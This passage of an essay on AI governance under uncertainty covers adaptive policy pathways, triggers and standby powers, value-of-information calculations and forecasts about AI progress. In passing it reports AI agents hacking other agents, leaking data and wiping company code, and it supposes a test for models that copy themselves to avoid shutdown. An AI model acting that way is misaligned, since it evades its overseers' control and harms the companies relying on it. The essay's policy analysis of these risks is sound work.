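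It is also unclear whether an agent should stick to a person's original views or change its position as the person might. After taking part directly, people changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 after being represented by an agent. An agent that sticks to what the person said in their interview may miss changes they would have made on hearing the arguments. If it changes its position, it may be guessing those changes correctly or simply giving in.

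About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited number of turns and using them to amplify human participation without replacing it. A legislature could use the agents to find out which sentences in a draft law people object to, and then ask those people directly what they would accept.

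## Policies that change course as evidence arrives

Most of the methods so far assume that the legislature chooses a policy once and keeps it. The legislature could instead pass a rule that sets out what officials should do now, what they should watch and when they should switch to a different policy. Suppose Congress makes developers disclose what their models can do, and government testers check every six months whether any model can copy itself onto another computer and avoid shutdown. Congress also passes a licensing law that comes into force only if the testers find such a model. The test is a signpost, an indicator that officials watch over time, and a positive result is the trigger, the value at which a pre-agreed change takes effect.

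People who expect a positive test result and people who don't could both vote for a rule that starts licensing only if the result is positive, and their agreement would be genuine. If the test works, licensing starts only if it would do good, so both sides would still want the rule if they agreed on how likely licensing was to do good. The hard parts are finding a test that works and making sure somebody acts on the result.

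### Planning for a rising Thames

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, turned this idea into a planning procedure and tried it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had already published a similar plan for London in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes that plan as a series of possible pathways, with a framework for switching between them. The Thames planners did not follow the Dutch procedure, but their work illustrates most of its steps:

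1. Planners define success and list the main uncertainties. In the Dutch case, success meant no floods for 100 years and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. On the Thames, the biggest uncertainty is the sea, which could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).
2. They work out where the present system would fall short if nobody did anything new.
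3. They list possible actions. London could improve the Thames Barrier (the movable gates that close against high tides), build a new barrier further downstream, or set land aside to store floodwater.
4. They find each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives. Climate London's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) lists thresholds by which improvements must be complete, such as an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Planners then use scenarios to estimate when each tipping point will arrive, which gives the action a "sell-by date".
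5. They join the actions into pathways, so that a new action takes over when the previous one stops working. The result looks like a metro map, with several routes to the same destination.
6. They pick a few preferred pathways. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest two to four that reflect different perspectives.
7. They choose signposts and triggers, and prepare responses. Some responses protect or correct the plan, and others take advantage of good news. If the plan's basic assumptions fail, the planners start again.
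8. They write down what to do now, which later options to keep open and what to monitor.

The tipping point is a condition, and only the sell-by date depends on a forecast, so two planners who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can accept the same threshold of 50 closures. The sell-by date only has to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues would be satisfied with an estimate of about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60.

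Planners review the Thames indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, moved several dates. Defences upstream of the barrier now need improving by 2050 instead of 2065, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. The original plan favoured two options, but their advantage had shrunk, so the agency is keeping all the options open.

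The new option has to work by 2070, and the agency allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction:

latest decision date = date of the tipping point − time needed to respond = 2070 − 30 = 2040

Keeping options open also takes work. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* calls for a plan by 2030 to secure land at the possible sites for a replacement barrier. From 2035 the agency will stop closing the current barrier for smaller river floods, so that it lasts until the replacement is ready.

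The Thames planners have some advantages that AI policymakers lack. Everyone accepts tide gauge readings and agrees that water flows over a wall that is too low. The sea also rises slowly enough for a review every five years, whereas the AI Futures Project's range for a profound jump in capabilities starts at two years. No one has proved that adaptive planning gives better results, and Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that watching one plan over time can't show this without a competing plan for comparison.

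Governments can still work out when to start preparing by subtracting the warning time from the setup time. If a signpost gives 18 months' warning and a licensing office takes three years to set up, the government has to start setting it up 18 months before the signpost changes.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base an AI strategy on this problem of lead time. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, and they want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

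1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. People are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
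4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments better information. Developers would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to a federal agency, and auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law. The proposals also include more government testing of models, security standards that make model weights harder to steal, and a reserve corps of private experts officials could call on in an emergency.

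They expect the burden on companies to be small. By their account, an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. But they would let governments spend almost without limit. They think a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would more than justify spending on a measure, even with a 95% chance that the money would be wasted.

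In a web preview of their essay, Winter and Bullock claim that optimists and pessimists should agree on building this capacity, even if they later disagree about how to use it. The claim holds for many people in the middle, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who support transparency, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. It is weaker for people whose views of AI risk are at either extreme.

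Someone in the mirage camp would reject the first assumption. Without it, the argument for unlimited spending fails, and the money might do more good in fraud investigations. Even someone who accepts the assumption could object that a 5% chance of helping would justify almost any project, so the argument doesn't show which projects to fund first.

Someone who is already fairly sure of the autonomous power view may want licensing now. If they give the mirage view no weight, licensing has the highest expected value in the score table once their weight on autonomous power passes about 52%. Winter and Bullock oppose licensing that authorises only systems already proven safe, partly because new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The preview lists a similar assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, which a pessimist has no reason to accept. The final essay's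 list of assumptions omits it.

Winter and Bullock answer that stricter policies have no realistic chance of passing soon, so pessimists should support these measures while still campaigning for more. This is good advice unless legislators treat preparation as a substitute for limits. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off, and might not be enough if serious danger were imminent.

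### Resilience as a hedge

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) argues for preparation from the standpoint of national competition. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. He therefore thinks countries should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

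On this measure, a country that adopts advanced AI later could overtake an earlier adopter. In a hypothetical case, one country gains 100 points a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents, for a net gain of 60. A second country starts three years later and gains the same 100 points a year but loses only 10, for a net gain of 90. Nine years after the first country starts, both have gained 540 points in total, and the second country is ahead from then on.

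This gives people who care mostly about growth or rivalry with China a reason to fund resilience. Resilience works as a hedge because a country that copes well with accidents benefits whether it reaches advanced AI first or late. But Jackson concentrates on futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and he assumes that AI brings sizeable benefits. His argument offers little to someone who thinks AI is mostly hype, or to someone who thinks the first serious loss of control could leave no chance to recover. He also doesn't address how the benefits and burdens are shared within a country.

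### What evidence is worth

A legislature can use the score table to estimate how much it should pay for better evidence. Suppose it gives autonomous power a weight of 0.3 and normal technology 0.7. If it has to choose now, standby powers are best:

0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 25.5

If it could learn the truth before choosing, it would adopt open release under normal technology and licensing under autonomous power:

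0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58

Perfect evidence is therefore worth 58 − 25.5 = 32.5 points, more than the standby powers themselves.

Late evidence is worth much less. Suppose the legislature waits, and by the time it learns the truth, no policy can score above 20 under autonomous power. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34, a gain of only 8.5.

An adaptive rule does better than waiting. The legislature could adopt standby powers now and switch to open release if the view that AI is a normal technology proves right. If the evidence comes too late for licensing, the legislature still has the standby powers.

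| What the legislature does | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Expected value | Gain from evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopts standby powers and keeps them | 15 | 50 | 25.5 | – |
| Waits and learns the truth in time | 40 | 100 | 58 | 32.5 |
| Waits and learns the truth late | 40 | 20 | 34 | 8.5 |
| Adopts standby powers, then learns the truth late | 40 | 50 | 43 | 17.5 |

These figures assume that open release is as valuable later as it is now. If a delay cut its score from 40 to 25, the last row would fall to 32.5 and the gain to 7.

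Real evidence is also imperfect. Suppose a test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the autonomous power view is right and 20% of the time if the normal technology view is right. An alarm increases the weight on autonomous power from 0.3 to about 0.63, and the legislature chooses licensing. Without an alarm, the weight falls to about 0.10, and the legislature chooses open release. The expected value with the test is 37.2, so the test is worth 11.7 points, about a third as much as perfect evidence.

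### Evidence that separates the worldviews

An accurate test can still be useless to the legislature. If an alarm is 90% likely under both worldviews, it doesn't change the weights. A test that shifts the weights slightly is also useless if standby powers remain the best choice whatever the result. Starting from a weight of 0.3, the legislature would switch to licensing only if an observation were at least about 2.6 times as likely under autonomous power as under normal technology, and to open release only if it were at least about 1.9 times as likely under normal technology as under autonomous power.

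A signpost is therefore useful if the two sides expect different readings while there is still time to act. High benchmark scores are a poor signpost because both teams behind the joint statement expected them. A better one would be whether AI progress speeds up sharply as AI systems take over more of the research, which only the *AI 2027* team expects.

Even this signpost could be ambiguous for years. A reader who commented on the statement in Asterisk imagined AI doing 60–70% of research tasks by 2027 while people still supplied the important ideas. Research would speed up, but without runaway acceleration. Each team could say it had expected this, one because people were still the bottleneck and the other because automation was not yet complete.

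Governments can help produce good evidence instead of waiting for it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to weigh the evidence a policy would produce along with its other advantages and drawbacks. They are struck by how little anyone knows about how attackers use AI, since the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Their approach complicates the choice of whether to release models openly, because open models make it easier for outsiders to study AI risks, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

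### The joint statement's forecasts in 2026

The two teams published their joint forecasts in November 2025, and by mid-2026 there was some evidence on several of them.

The joint statement's forecast about benchmarks included SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, as a test that AI might soon master. People now dispute what high benchmark scores mean. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the most widely used version of SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, though faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is.

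Both teams had expected AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, before strong AGI arrived. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock noted reports from engineers at some leading AI companies that current AI systems were writing a significant majority of the code for the next ones. Winter and Bullock call this an early version of recursive self-improvement. Someone in the normal technology camp could reply that writing code was never the main obstacle. The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much faster the research is going, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right.

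The teams had also expected AI to work mostly as a tool until strong AGI arrived, without operating by itself for long periods. Jackson cites a 2026 news report of AI agents hacking other AI agents inside companies. He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Neither source shows how long agents work without supervision, so they are weak evidence against the forecast.

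Someone in the autonomous power camp could see such hacking as an early sign that more capable agents will be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat deceptive AI as an engineering problem for developers to solve, and someone who agrees could blame companies for using agents without enough safeguards. Both readings support tighter limits on what agents can access, so the hacking is stronger evidence for those limits than for either worldview.

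The evidence on reliability matched what both teams expected. Jackson cites news reports of agents leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' code, though such reports don't show how often agents fail. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years of the statement and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

Both sides could cite the figures on adoption to support their views. In the Deloitte survey, almost a quarter of the companies said they were using AI agents at least moderately. One side can say this is a lot for such a new tool, and the other can reply that most companies use agents little or not at all, even though the survey covered only companies that already use AI. The two teams disagreed in much the same way about the surveys of doctors.

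The two teams emphasise different evidence. According to Asterisk, the three *AI 2027* forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later during 2025, in response to events and improvements to their forecasting model. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how defenders have adapted to automated tools that find software flaws. Neither development brings the teams much closer, because the later dates still fall within about a decade and successful defence against hackers doesn't contradict the *AI 2027* team's forecast about automated research.

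### When somebody rewrites the trigger

People can dispute whether a trigger has been reached, ignore it, or change it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it replaced that version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

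A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses while less careful rivals continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But competition was always the most likely reason for breaking the pledge, and the new condition removes the pause in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

Revising a plan isn't always a sign of bad faith. The Environment Agency also rewrote its plan, but it did so on a schedule it had announced in advance, and it moved its deadlines earlier after reviewing the evidence. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened a commitment that restricted its own actions. A company can still pause without such a commitment, but outsiders can't plan around a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

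A legislature could make a trigger harder to evade by putting it in law, having an independent body take the measurements, and making the response automatic unless legislators vote to stop it. It would also have to settle the details beforehand, such as whether the trigger covers a model that copies itself in a laboratory test or only one that does so on a real network.

A trigger that is too hard to change can become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update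 such definitions. Congress could allow this but require its own vote on any change that weakened the trigger. The agency could then still lower the threshold as training became cheaper.

### Abused or never used

Standby powers can fail in two ways. Officials may use them when there is no danger, or fail to use them when there is. Suppose a false alarm under normal technology does as much harm as licensing, and a missed alarm under autonomous power leaves the world as if there were no policy. If f is the chance of a false alarm under normal technology and m is the chance of a missed one under autonomous power, the expected value at the 0.3 and 0.7 weights is:

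0.7 × (15 − 55f) + 0.3 × (50 − 50m) = 25.5 − 38.5f − 15m

The next-best policies, transparency rules and open release, both score 10. If no alarms are missed, standby powers score better than both unless the chance of a false alarm exceeds about 40%. At these weights, each percentage point added to the chance of a false alarm worsens the score for standby powers more than twice as much as a point added to the chance of a missed alarm. At equal weights the two effects would be almost the same, so people with different worldviews will want different triggers.

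The formula doesn't include deliberate abuse, such as a president using the powers against a company he dislikes. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this danger. They point to a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might need those same powers in a real emergency.

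Their other proposals, such as skilled testers and protection for whistleblowers, are harder to turn against citizens. But none of them would stop a dangerous model, and a government that has only information may have to improvise powers to act during a crisis, when it faces the fewest checks. A narrow power that lapses after a few weeks unless a judge renews it would be safer than a broad power or none. It wouldn't help if officials were too cautious to use it, so the law could also require them to publish their reasons whenever they decline to act on a trigger.

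### Choices that nobody can reverse

A policy can change course only if earlier choices left another option open. In the Dutch case, planners could protect the land around a large lake either by letting the lake rise with the sea or by installing huge pumps to hold its level steady. Haasnoot and colleagues note that choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake later to store more fresh water.

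Releasing a model openly is a more extreme case, because nobody can recall the copies. At the 0.3 and 0.7 weights, open release has an expected value of 10. If the legislature secures the release of the most powerful models today and learns the truth tomorrow, the value stays at 10, because the legislature can no longer act on what it learns. If it waits a day instead, the same evidence raises the value to 58.

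Theft of a model's weights can remove the same option. As Winter and Bullock point out, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can delay the release until defences are ready, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Security is therefore worth paying for even if the legislature later chooses open release.

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A licensing law could outlast the fears behind it, and the small firms it drove out might not come back after its repeal. An expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win a vote to keep the law. Model weights can't be withdrawn once released, but governments and companies can release them in stages, starting with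 models whose abilities people have already studied for a year or two. Each stage would produce evidence about misuse before the next, more capable model was released.
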